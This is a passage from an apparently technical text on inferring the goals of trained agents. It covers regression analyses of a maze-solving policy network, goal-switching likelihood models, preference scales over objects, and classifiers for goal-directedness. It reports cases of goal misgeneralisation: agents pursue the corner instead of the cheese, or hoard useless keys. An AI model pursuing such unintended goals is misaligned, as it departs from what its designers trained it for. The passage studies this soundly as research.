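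Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined these agents in more detail in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Agents trained with a 1 by 1 or 2 by 2 region never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 squares, but those trained with larger regions sometimes did. Most of the study concerns the agent trained with a 5 by 5 region. This agent sees the whole maze at once.

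### The decision square

The mazes have no loops, so only one shortest path connects any two squares. The paths from the start to the cheese and to the corner are identical at first, then separate and never rejoin. Mini and colleagues call the square where the paths separate the *decision square*. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, the maze has no decision square. The episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese, so a recording of such a maze gives no evidence about whether the mouse was seeking the cheese or the corner.

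Steps before the decision square don't favour either goal, because both goals have the same best action there. The mouse has five actions, including "do nothing". If the error rate is 10%, the best action has a probability of 0.9 and each of the other four has a probability of 0.025. Turning towards the cheese at the decision square therefore favours the cheese goal by ln 36, or 3.58 nats. Each further step in that direction adds the same amount, but all these steps may follow from one choice. It is therefore safer to count one choice per maze and collect data from many mazes.

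### Predicting where the mouse goes

Mini and colleagues drew 10,000 mazes at random from a set of a million and recorded one run of the agent in each. They discarded mazes without a decision square and those with the cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 region, where it had been in training. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 mazes. This is the base rate, the accuracy of always predicting "cheese".

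The researchers tried 11 features to find out what distinguishes the mazes where the agent missed the cheese. Ten were distances between landmarks, measured both in a straight line and in steps through the maze. The landmarks were the cheese, the decision square, the top-right square and the 5 by 5 region around it. The last was the cheese's straight-line distance from the bottom-left of the game grid.

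They used *logistic regression*, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability:

P(reaches cheese) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)))

Each x is a feature and each b is a coefficient to fit. If the coefficient of a distance is negative, the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when that distance is large. The fit maximises the log-probability of the observed outcomes minus a penalty proportional to |b₁| + |b₂| + …. This penalty, known as ℓ₁ regularisation, sets the coefficients of unhelpful features to exactly zero. The researchers fitted the regression to 80% of the mazes and tested it on the other 20%.

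Six features beat the base rate when used alone.

| Feature | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Straight line, cheese to 5 by 5 region | 77.5% |
| Straight line, cheese to corner square | 77.3% |
| Straight line, cheese to decision square | 76.1% |
| Steps, cheese to decision square | 75.4% |
| Steps, cheese to 5 by 5 region | 73.5% |
| Steps, cheese to corner square | 73.2% |

The other five scored between 70.8% and 71.3%. They included every distance from the decision square to the corner.

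Many of these features overlap. The top two in the table measure almost the same thing, so a regression that uses both can give one a large positive coefficient and the other a large negative one without changing its predictions much. In that case, we couldn't learn anything about the agent from either coefficient. Each feature had a negative coefficient when used alone. To find features they could interpret, Mini and colleagues fitted all six together on 2,000 random splits of the data and found that only three coefficients stayed negative.

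They also refitted the regression on 200 random subsets of the features. According to the paper, the same three never changed sign. In an earlier blog post on the same data, two of the paper's authors, Peli and Alex, report that the distance from the cheese to the corner did so a few times. (The paper also prints one of the three coefficients from the six-feature regression as 0.523, where the blog post has −0.523. The paper's own account of the signs makes sense only with the minus.)

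A regression on the three stable features alone was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 84.1% for all six.

| Feature | Coefficient | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, cheese to corner square | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Steps, decision square to cheese | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Straight line, decision square to cheese | −0.516 | 81.7% |

The three features reduce the share of wrong predictions from 28.6% to 17.6%. No set of features could get this to zero, because the agent picks its actions partly at random and the researchers recorded only one run per maze.

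The intercept, b₀, is 1.355. Together with the coefficients, it makes sense only if each distance is measured in standard deviations from its average. In that case, the mouse reaches the cheese about 79% of the time when all three distances are average, and about 49% when the cheese is one standard deviation further from the corner. These percentages are only a rough guide, because Mini and colleagues warn against relying on the size of the coefficients and regard their signs and stability as better evidence.

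### Thirteen agents

They then ran the three-feature regression on every agent trained with a region of side 3 to 15, using about 550 mazes for each.

| Side of region in training | Straight line, cheese to corner | Steps, decision square to cheese | Straight line, decision square to cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.94 | −0.68 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.44 | −0.28 | −0.48 |
| 5 | −1.28 | −0.35 | −0.75 |
| 6 | −1.36 | −1.61 | −0.32 |
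| 7 | −1.67 | −1.09 | −0.21 |
| 8 | −1.83 | −0.76 | −0.61 |
| 9 | −1.94 | −0.93 | −0.11 |
| 10 | −2.08 | −1.05 | −0.04 |
| 11 | −1.21 | −1.10 | 0 |
| 12 | −1.73 | −0.86 | 0 |
| 13 | −2.29 | −1.00 | −0.05 |
| 14 | −1.39 | −0.74 | 0.15 |
| 15 | −1.73 | −0.66 | −0.40 |

The distance from the cheese to the corner has a negative coefficient for all 13 agents, between −1.21 and −2.29. The number of steps to the cheese also has a negative coefficient for every agent. Neither effect can be a quirk of one network, but these aren't 13 independent confirmations, because the agents share a training method and faced the same kind of maze.

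The coefficient for the corner distance doesn't shrink as the region grows, even though agents trained with larger regions reach the cheese more often. The coefficient measures how much an agent's success varies with the cheese's distance from the corner. Even if an agent rarely misses the cheese, most of its misses can still happen when the cheese is far from the corner.

There is much weaker evidence for an effect of the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese. Its coefficient is zero for three agents, positive for one and close to zero for several others. These coefficients don't rule out an effect, because the distance has a correlation of 0.886 with the number of steps, and 550 mazes may be too few to separate the two. But Peli and Alex found that dropping this feature did not reduce accuracy in a second batch of 10,000 runs of the 5 by 5 agent.

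This matters because the paper concludes from this feature that visual closeness to the cheese activates the agent's pursuit of it, which is one of its more striking claims. An agent that only discounted later rewards would respond to the number of steps to the cheese, not to how near it looks. The team predicted the effect before the project began, as Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) explain in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, their first blog post on the agent. The effect deserves some extra credit for having been predicted in advance, but it has the least support of the three.

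### What a single goal would have hidden

Suppose an investigator had compared only two goals for the 5 by 5 agent, the cheese and the corner. For simplicity, they count one choice per maze and treat every run that missed the cheese as a choice of the corner. They then fit an error rate of at most 0.5 for each goal. The log-likelihood of the 5,239 runs is about 500 nats higher for the cheese than for the corner. The investigator would report that the agent has the intended goal and makes an error in 28.6% of mazes.

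The regression shows that these errors are concentrated in mazes where the cheese is far from the corner. This pattern is lost when a likelihood for one goal adds up the evidence from all the mazes. The regression also uses a likelihood, but lets the chance of reaching the cheese vary from maze to maze.

However, the regression uses only the outcome of each run, so it doesn't show where the mouse went when it missed the cheese. In some mazes, it didn't go to the corner either. The outcome can also be misleading about what happened at the decision square, for two reasons.

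A long path to the cheese gives the mouse more chances to go wrong, so the number of steps could predict failure even if the mouse always turned towards the cheese. Peli and Alex checked this by editing mazes by hand. When they lengthened the path from the decision square to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, the mouse reliably became less likely to turn towards the cheese at that square.

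The other is accidental success, as with the coins in CoinRun. When Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, the mouse was still more likely to follow the direct path to a square if that square was close to its usual route to the top right, so it may reach some cheese near that route by accident. Running the agent in the same mazes with invisible cheese would show how often this happens and how much of the corner effect it explains.

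### One fixed goal, two fixed goals or a variable pull

A *fixed corner goal* fits the agents that trained with a 1 by 1 or 2 by 2 region. It doesn't fit the agent that trained with a 5 by 5 region, which left the route to the corner and reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes where it had to choose. Accidents could explain some of these successes, but surely not that many.

Perhaps the agent values both the corner and the cheese, each by a *fixed amount*, and prefers whichever is worth more after discounting. It then chooses the cheese if

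γᵃ V_cheese > γᵇ V_corner

where a is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, b is the number of steps from there to the corner, and γ is the discount factor. The cheese should become less likely as a increases and more likely as b increases. Straight-line distances should make no difference once a and b are known.

The prediction about a is correct. The regression also supports the prediction about b, although b was useless as a feature on its own. The path from the cheese to the corner always goes through the decision square, so its length is a + b. When Peli and Alex added this length to the three stable features, accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.1%, and the new coefficient was positive, at 1.10. Since a was already in the regression, the positive coefficient for a + b means that a longer path from the decision square to the corner makes the mouse more likely to choose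 the cheese, as expected if it has two fixed values.

Peli and Alex decided not to interpret this feature because its coefficient is negative when used alone. But the sign changes simply because a + b, on its own, partly stands in for a, which has the opposite effect. A commenter on the first blog post made a similar point about the straight-line distance from the decision square to the corner region, which also had a positive coefficient. The mouse may be less likely to go to the corner if the corner is further away.

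Two fixed values still can't explain the strongest effect, which is that of the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. Its coefficient is −2.18 even with a and a + b in the regression. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the mouse goes four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner in one maze, but won't go two squares out of its way for cheese further from the corner in another. If the values were fixed, a mouse that made the longer detour should have made the shorter one too, especially as the corner was presumably further off in the second maze. The discount factor is also hard to reconcile with fixed values. Langosco and colleagues trained the agents with γ at 0.999, which makes a reward 20 steps further away worth only 2% less, so a few extra steps should hardly ever change the mouse's choice.

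That leaves a *pull towards the cheese that varies with distance*, strongest when the cheese is near the corner and only a few steps from the mouse. Peli and Alex point out that training rewarded the mouse for turning towards cheese under these conditions. This account fits the regression best, but the team chose its features after watching videos of the agent, which gave it an advantage. Testing on separate mazes guards against fitting noise, but the result is still a list of influences rather than a goal that predicts every step.

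The pull could also vary without the agent's goal changing from maze to maze. Peli and Alex describe a single reward that might produce the same pattern. At each step, the mouse gets more reward the closer it is to the top-right corner, plus a constant amount if it is on the cheese. It discounts later rewards and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the episode. Such a mouse would expect to stay on the cheese and collect both kinds of reward, so cheese near the corner would be worth more to it. They doubt that this reward would predict the agent's behaviour well in detail, but they didn't test it. An investigator could test it by calculating its likelihood over whole trajectories, including the steps that the regression ignores.

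### Checking inside the network

Mini and colleagues also changed the network's internal activations, a check that doesn't depend on the regression. About halfway through, the network computes 128 grids of numbers, called channels, and in 11 of them the high values follow the cheese around the maze. The researchers replaced the values in these 11 channels with those from a different maze. This changed the mouse's most likely action at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% if it was in the same place. The agent must therefore be responding to the cheese, not just reaching it by chance. Raising a single number in one channel often drew the mouse to the matching part of the maze, though these edits worked less well the further the target was from the route to the corner. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving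 policy network* (2023) describes a similar pattern in the last convolutional layer, where many channels favour a particular direction. They point towards the cheese when it is in the top-right 5 by 5 region, and often towards the corner when it isn't.

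## Agents with several goals or changing goals

Some of the maze agents responded to both the corner and the cheese, so neither goal alone predicted their behaviour well. An agent can also switch goals during an episode. In either case, an investigator who fits one fixed goal at a time may find that none fits and wrongly conclude that the agent has no goal.

Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a long corridor, with cheese at the left end and a coin at the right end, and can only move left or right. It takes ten steps towards the coin, turns round, and takes ten steps towards the cheese. Although the agent changed direction only once in 20 steps, half of its moves are good and half are bad under either goal. The best-fitting error rate is therefore 0.5, which gives a log-likelihood of −13.86, the same as random choice. Averaging over all error rates gives −15.17.

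### Letting the goal change

Baker and colleagues had pointed out that people often change goals partway through a journey, and Orseau and colleagues extended their goal mixture to allow for this. After step t, the agent keeps its goal with probability t/(t+1). With probability 1/(t+1), it draws a goal afresh from the starting probabilities. The chance of a fresh draw is therefore 1/2 after the first step, 1/10 after the ninth and 1/100 after the 99th. (The draw can return the old goal, so the chance of a real change is slightly lower.)

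Let w_t(u) be the probability, just before step t, that the agent is pursuing goal u. After each move, the investigator updates it:

w_{t+1}(u) = t/(t+1) × w_t(u) π_u(a_t|s_t) / Σ_v w_t(v) π_v(a_t|s_t) + 1/(t+1) × w_1(u)

The fraction containing the sum is Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to goals that predicted the last move. The final term adds a little probability to every goal, so a goal that explained the early moves badly can recover later. The sum is the probability of the move, and multiplying these sums over all the steps gives the likelihood.

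In the corridor, with an error rate of 10%, a fixed goal scores −24.08 and the switching model scores −6.94. When the agent turns round, the switching model gives the cheese a probability of only 5%, so it predicts the first step back poorly. Three steps later, that probability has risen to 94%. However, a reactive rule that uses only the last action can learn to keep going the same way, and it scores −7.70. This is too close to the switching model's score to show whether the agent changed its goal or just kept walking until something made it turn.

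Orseau and his co-authors tried the model in a layout with more choices. Their triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it, and goes to the green balloon. (The paper calls the abandoned balloon magenta in one place and blue in others, but only blue fits the calculated probabilities.) The negative log-likelihood is 92.1 with one fixed goal, because the route is a very poor way to reach any single balloon, 64.5 with reactive rules, and 30.3 with goals that can change. The rules fit 28 nats better than a fixed goal but 34 nats worse than changing goals, so an investigator would have preferred the rules only if they had not allowed goals to change.

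The probabilities along the route also show when the triangle's movements gave evidence about its goal. From step 3 to step 19, it seemed to be heading for one of the balloons other than the magenta one, and this became clearer when it entered a corridor at step 10. After it turned round, its new target was uncertain until it entered the middle corridor, which made green almost certain.

Langosco and colleagues left out switching between goals when they checked their definition of goal misgeneralisation in a gridworld. This made no difference for their scripted agents, which never changed target. But without switching, the definition could classify an agent that competently pursues two wrong goals in turn as a capability failure.

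### The cost of a switch

If an investigator could choose a new goal for each step after seeing it, they could explain almost any behaviour. There is a balloon in nearly every direction, so a random walk would look like a series of very short, perfectly executed trips towards balloons.

The switching model prevents this because a switch after step t lowers the log-likelihood by about ln(t + 1) + ln G nats, where G is the number of goals. With four balloons, the penalty for a switch after step 20 is 4.43 nats. The ln G term alone is 1.39 nats, the same as the penalty for treating one move as a random choice among four, so a switch that explains only one move is never worthwhile. With an error rate of 10% and one good move per square, the log-probability of each step towards the new goal is 3.30 nats higher under that goal than under the old one. Two such steps are enough to justify the switch.

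If the agent never switches goals, allowing for switches reduces the log-likelihood only slightly. The reduction is at most ln(t + 1) after t steps, or 4.6 nats after 100 steps.

The schedule suits agents that settle on a goal, but not those that keep changing goals. After an agent has patrolled between two balloons for 1,000 steps, the schedule penalises its next turn more than its first, even though turning is by then its most predictable habit. The comparison also somewhat favours goals over rules, because the model lets the goal change but not the rule. An investigator could let both change and penalise changes in either.

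Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, let the chance of a change depend on what has happened so far. The investigator chooses the number of goals, K, and a program works out the K rewards and when each one applied. A small neural network with memory takes in the trajectory and gives each goal k a probability f_k at each step. The program then calculates goal k's share of the step:

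share of goal k = f_k π_k(a|s) / Σ_j f_j π_j(a|s)

It retrains the network to predict these shares, refits each reward to the steps weighted by that reward's share, and repeats. The investigator can add penalties for rapid changes.

They tested this on a 5 by 5 grid where an agent heading for one corner kept meeting barriers. After c barriers, the agent switched to the opposite corner with probability 0.15c, up to a maximum of 0.9. The method recovered both goals and placed the switches after repeated barriers, which a schedule based only on time can't do. It also divided the movements of ten thirsty mice in a 127-node labyrinth into seeking water, going home and exploring. On held-out data, it scored −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL, an earlier method that also allows for history. The score rose as they added goals but levelled off from four, and they chose three.

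I would treat the held-out scores with some caution because, in the grid and the labyrinth, the network's input at each step includes the action taken at that step. If the scores use the same input, the network can select a goal to fit an action already in its input, which amounts to free switching. Giving the network only the earlier actions would remove this doubt.

### Surplus keys

An agent can also pursue two things at once without changing its goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes containing keys and chests. Touching a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. Only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

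In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys it already had, which the game displays in the top-right corner of the screen. The researchers describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests".

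That description could mean two different candidates. One is "collect keys", which gives chests no value. The other is a weighted combination:

R = w_key × (keys collected) + w_chest × (chests opened)

"Collect keys" is a poor explanation of training. A policy that picks up every key and avoids every chest achieves this goal perfectly but earns no reward, so nearly every training level is distinguishing under the definition from Abdel Sadek and colleagues. A key collector would still open some chests by bumping into them, especially where chests are plentiful, but its last key would often go unused. If the goal gives positive weight to both collecting keys and opening chests, the best policy in a training maze is to collect every key and open a chest with each, which is also what the designers wanted. This combined goal differs from the intended objective only when there are more keys than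 the chests require.

The two candidates also predict different behaviour once the agent has collected all the keys and a chest remains. Under "collect keys", nothing is left to gain, so each of the four moves has a probability of 1/4. Under the combination, a step towards the chest has a probability of 0.9 if the error rate is 10% and only one move is good. Each such step favours the combination by 1.28 nats.

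Measuring the weights takes more care. Suppose the agent is holding a key at a junction, with another key a steps away in one direction and a chest b steps away in the other. It can come back for whichever it leaves. If it discounts later rewards only slightly, it should take the key first when

w_key / a > w_chest / b

An agent that is equally likely to go for a key six steps away or a chest two steps away values the key about three times as much as the chest. With a discount factor as high as 0.999, the agent gains very little by choosing the better order, so its choices may be erratic. Several chests should also remain, because if opening the last chest ends the episode, even an agent that cares much more about chests would collect every spare key first.

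"Collect keys" is the special case where w_chest is zero, so a combination with fitted weights always fits at least as well. The extra freedom therefore needs a penalty, as it does with an open list of goals. For example, if five ratios of the weights are equally likely, the penalty is ln 5, or 1.61 nats.

An agent that collects keys and then opens chests may look as though it has switched goals, but a fixed weighting of the two goals predicts the same change, because the keys have run out. It makes sense to try fixed weights before a model in which the goals switch. Fixed weights can't explain why an agent turns round in a corridor when nothing in the maze has changed. They also can't explain why an agent pursues the displayed keys, unless the reward counts pictures of keys as keys.

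### From one goal to a scale of preferences

In the experiment with a yellow gem and a red line, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). We could say that its goal is "reach the yellow object" and that it errs 11% of the time. We could also give each object a score v and let the choice depend on the difference:

P(gem) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v_gem − v_line)))

An 89% preference then corresponds to a difference of 2.09. The two descriptions fit equally well when there are only two objects, but with more than two, the scores make extra predictions. For example, if the odds are 3 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C, they must be 6 to 1 for A over C.

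The 89% figure may be weaker evidence of a preference than it seems. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that shrinking the game's picture to the 64 by 64 pixels the agent receives made the line invisible about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time. In many of the mazes, the agent may have gone to the gem because it was the only object visible.

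They built a simpler version with 5 by 5 mazes, no dead ends, and objects that stay visible when the picture shrinks. They trained over 1,000 agents and tested them on more than 10 million episodes. In a typical experiment, they tested 100 agents, each on the same 1,000 new levels. The agents differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels.

They measured preference and capability separately. *Preference* was the share of episodes in which the agent reached a given object first. *Capability* was the average length of an episode, which was about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. An agent that chooses each object half the time could be competent but indifferent, or it could be lost, and the episode length shows which. They found that an agent heading for a line stepped on a second, invisible object about 20% of the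 time, so they counted 80% as a full preference. An agent that does well on most levels but gets stuck on the rest can have a longer average episode than a random one, though they rarely saw this.

Most agents trained on a yellow line strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. When the line was green instead, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. The two groups differed only in their random seeds, and both kept their skills.

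Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to how the agent receives colour. The picture has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent that learned to find the yellow line through the red channel can't see a green line, so it goes to the gem. One that learned to use the green channel can see both objects. This explains why the agents differ, but by itself it doesn't explain why those using the green channel prefer the line, since the gem is just as bright in that channel. They may prefer the line because of its shape.

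A further test only partly supports the channel explanation. With plain black backgrounds, an agent's preference for a green line over a red one accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference for the yellow gem over the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, as though it cared about both colour and shape. Among 512 agents trained on a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A goal fitted to one agent may therefore be wrong for another trained the same way.

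### Scores for 24 objects

Brown and Young tested the idea of a single score per object on a much larger set. The 12 training objects combined three colours with four shapes. Their analysis of preferences covered 108 agents, of which 12 trained on one object and 96 trained on one object and then another. Another 190 agents trained with a distractor, an object that earned no reward, in at least some of their mazes, for a total of 298 agents. The tests added a new colour and two new shapes, giving 24 objects, or 276 pairs.

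The scores were fitted with the Elo system, which is used to rate chess players. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. "Reach neither object" was also treated as a competitor, with its score set to zero, so the agent would usually fail to reach an object with a negative score before time ran out.

The scores were 89.73% accurate on held-out pairs, excluding near-ties where the shares differed by less than 10 percentage points. The predicted share was off by about 9 points on average. A single scale therefore describes most of these agents' choices, though it doesn't explain where the preferences came from.

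This is partly because earlier goals persist. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage never rewarded either. When both stages share a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grows stronger and its preference for the new one develops less. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more, and crosses much less, than an agent trained only on the red cross.

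### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young's method, *latent policy gradients*, predicts an agent's preferences from its training history without observing the agent. It represents the agent by ten numbers, w, one for each colour and shape. An object's value is

v = φ · Sw

where φ lists the object's features and S is a table, shared by all agents, that sets how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects another. The probability of reaching a lone object before time runs out is e^v / (1 + e^v). The method simulates each training stage by adjusting w in small steps to make the agent more likely to reach that stage's goal. An extra term favours randomness, so the adjustment stops when the goal's value reaches a fixed level, 1/τ.

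A simplified case shows how this produces the observed effects. Suppose that features don't affect one another, start at zero and are all learned equally fast, and that training stops when the goal's value is 2. The table gives the resulting values.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

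After training on the red diamond, a red cross already has a value of 1 because it is red. Training on the red cross only has to add another 1, which it splits equally between red and cross. The cross ends up with half the value it would have had without the earlier training, and the diamond keeps its value. In this simplified case, the agent would prefer a red diamond, worth 2.5, to its most recent goal, the red cross, worth 2.

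The full method has 57 adjustable numbers, which Brown and Young fitted to the agents' choices. They measured its error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of nats by which its predictions fall short of the observed frequencies. The table compares it with simpler methods on training histories left out of the fitting, and on two-stage agents after fitting only to one-stage agents.

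| Method | Histories left out | Two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Same, using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Ignoring the first stage makes the predictions much worse, so the earlier training matters, though the order of the stages matters less. When Brown and Young fitted their method, latent policy gradients, to all the data, its error was 0.151. Fitting a separate score to every object for every agent gives an error of 0.092, the lowest that any method with one score per object could achieve. Using only the training history, latent policy gradients closes nearly 80% of the gap between uninformed guessing and that limit.

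It picked the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases in the full data, but in only 79.0% when they excluded episodes that reached neither object. They trained each agent with only one seed. Brown and Young argue that the many similar training histories make up for this, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that some of the remaining error is luck that can't be predicted from any training history.

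### Why shape won here and colour won there

Shape influenced Brown and Young's agents more than colour did, whereas colour had more influence in the experiments with gems and lines. Differences in the pictures probably explain much of this. In the largest of the original mazes, a gem or line took up one to four pixels, too few to show its shape, while Brown and Young drew each object in a square of 16 by 16 pixels. But shapes were also visible in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's small mazes, where most agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line, so visibility can't be the whole reason.

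The choice of colours also matters. A yellow gem shares a channel with a yellow line, while Brown and Young's red, green and blue objects each had their own channel. Their black objects were the same colour as the walls, which makes black a poor guide to the goal.

Shape also beats colour only on average. Brown and Young fitted a strength to each feature: 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for rings and pluses, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. An agent trained on a red cross mostly pursued crosses, but one trained on a red diamond mostly pursued red things. Brown and Young cite earlier findings that networks of this type favour shape when they classify images. Nobody has yet tested their agents with yellow objects, or the gem and line agents with crosses, which would show how much the results depend on the particular objects.

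### Training history as a source of priors

These results suggest a better way to set prior probabilities for candidate goals than weighting them equally or favouring short descriptions. An investigator could retrain the agent with 20 different seeds and count how many of the new agents follow each goal. If 15 follow colour and five follow shape, the prior odds for colour are 3 to 1. Latent policy gradients would take less compute because it needs no retraining, but it gives only one prediction per training history. The investigator would have to judge how confident to be in that prediction from the method's errors on other agents. The probability that an agent picks an object also isn't the probability that a goal is correct. If an agent picks the gem 75% of the time, that doesn't mean there is a 75% chance that it always wants the gem.

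Such a prior should include goals from every stage of training, since a goal from the first stage may explain the agent's behaviour better than one from the last. But the prior can cover only the features in the model. Brown and Young's ten numbers describe colours and shapes, so they give no starting probability for "reach the top-right corner" or "move right".

Like any prior, the agent's training history matters most when few recordings are informative. If the test levels rarely distinguish between the goals, it may be the best evidence available.

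## Agents too complex for exact calculation

An exact likelihood requires the value of every action in every state the agent might reach, for each candidate goal. The 5 by 5 grid has only 25 states. The CoinRun agent sees an image of 64 by 64 pixels, each with three colour values from 0 to 255, so the number of possible images has almost 30,000 digits. Only a tiny fraction of these can occur in the game, but there are still far too many to calculate action values for each one. Agents that act on text have the same problem.

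It is also unclear what such an agent perceives. The likelihood formula uses the recorded state, but the agent acts on whatever its network picks up from the picture. In the experiment with the yellow gem and the red line, the line was often invisible to the agent. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that neural networks might let MEG scale to larger problems, but a more flexible reward function doesn't show what the agent perceived.

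### Approximate methods

An investigator can *train a reference agent* for each candidate goal and give it the recorded images. The reference agent's network outputs a probability for each action, and multiplying the probabilities of the recorded actions gives an approximate likelihood. This takes much less computation than waiting for retrained agents to reproduce a whole trajectory. The reference agent for the coin has to train on levels that place the coin in different positions, or it too will probably learn to run right.

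The main source of error is that reference agents differ in style as well as in goal. Suppose one reference agent gives the recorded actions a typical probability of 0.6 and another gives them 0.5. Over 1,000 steps, the first agent's goal leads by 182 nats, but the lead may only reflect how early each agent tends to jump. Training several agents per goal with different random seeds shows how much of the lead is due to style. If two agents trained to get the coin differ from each other by 150 nats, a lead of 182 nats is weak evidence for the first goal.

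A second method is to *estimate action values from sampled episodes*. A program returns the game to a recorded state, tries each action, has a reference agent continue from there many times, and averages the reward under the candidate goal. The averages are too low if the reference agent plays badly, and they are noisy. With a discount factor of 0.999, wasting a move lowers the value by only 0.1%. If the reference agent reaches the target in half its runs, that is a difference of about 0.0005. An average over 100 runs has a standard error of 0.05, so sampling can detect a fatal jump but not a small detour.

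*Simplifying the environment to a map* makes exact calculation possible. This loses almost nothing in the maze game, which already takes place on a grid. But a map of a CoinRun level would leave out the character's speed and the enemies' movements, so a sensible pause to let an enemy pass would look like a mistake.

The crudest method is to *compare outcomes* with those of a random agent and a competent one:

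relative score = (agent − random) / (competent − random)

In the coin scores from Armstrong and colleagues, the standard CoinRun agent scored 59.13, random rightward moves scored 55.50, and an agent trained to pursue the coin scored 71.70. With the last two as the lower and upper baselines, the standard agent's relative score is (59.13 − 55.50) / (71.70 − 55.50), or 22%. If the random agent had never left the start and had scored zero, the relative score would have been 82%. The relative score depends heavily on the choice of baseline, and it isn't a probability that the agent has the goal.

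### Training a classifier on policies

Xu and Rivera avoid calculating likelihoods by training a classifier. Their measure compares how likely a policy is to result from optimising a random reward and from random choice, which is hard to calculate in a large environment. But if a classifier trained on equal numbers of both kinds gives a probability p that policy π came from optimising a reward, Bayes' rule gives the policy's goal-directedness as

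G(π) = p / (1 − p)

so a policy with p = 0.9 has a score of 9.

They also tried to distinguish policies trained on sparse rewards, where only a few states matter, from those trained on rewards in every state, on the idea that sparse rewards require an agent to look further ahead. Their classifiers failed in small random environments but succeeded in Taxi, a game with 500 states in which a taxi picks up a passenger and drops them off. The classifiers learned from 50 agents trained on sparse rewards, which covered 1% of states, and 50 trained on rewards in every state.

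Further checks raised doubts about what the Taxi classifiers had learned. Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in some policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops, and the ratings hardly changed. They then swapped the actions in pairs, which changed where the taxi went but not where it stayed put, and the ratings were again the same. They concluded that the classifiers probably responded to something like how often the taxi stayed put, and they describe the Taxi results as inconclusive.

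Xu and Rivera's last experiment used LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They fine-tuned copies on maths problems, with feedback on one random token (a word or piece of a word) per text, on ten, or on all of them. A classifier that used the copies' internal activations ranked them correctly by how much feedback they had received, even when they were fine-tuned on a different set of problems. This shows that sparse feedback leaves traces in a network, but falls far short of showing that the network has a goal. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the classifier may have detected quirks of the fine-tuning process.

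These experiments measure how goal-directed a policy is without identifying its goal, but the same technique could compare two candidate goals. An investigator could train 100 agents to reach the coin and 100 to move right, then train a classifier to tell recordings of the two groups apart. If the classifier gives probability p that a recording comes from the coin group, p / (1 − p) estimates the Bayes factor for the coin goal over moving right, since the groups are equal in size. The Taxi results suggest that, as a precaution, the investigator should also alter some recordings so that the behaviour no longer serves either goal, and check that the classifier's confidence falls.

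### A language model on a grid

Later work has tried to separate an agent's goal from its skill and its knowledge. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe two such attempts in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Everitt and colleagues (2025) measured language models' goal-directedness relative to each model's capabilities, and found that it differed from performance. Bellot and colleagues (2025) proved that behaviour reveals less about an agent's goal when the agent's internal model of the world differs from the real one.

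Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI. They showed it each grid in full as text and told it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, with six wall densities. The model attempted each of the 300 grids ten times. For comparison, the researchers used a search algorithm to compute the best moves.

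The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Its accuracy was 100% on grids with no interior walls and 66.6% in mazes with no loops.

Reflecting or rotating the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that the model responds to the task rather than to incidental features of the grid. The evidence is weak if the original grids already had random starts and goals. A model biased towards moving right would then do well on some grids and badly on others before and after a rotation, so its average wouldn't change.

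Arghal and colleagues also added objects that looked like goals. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistakes were moves towards the key. In another layout, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key 67.3% of the time. Something other than the key may have led it to take that path, and they don't report how often it took the same path without the key.

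### Reading the model's map

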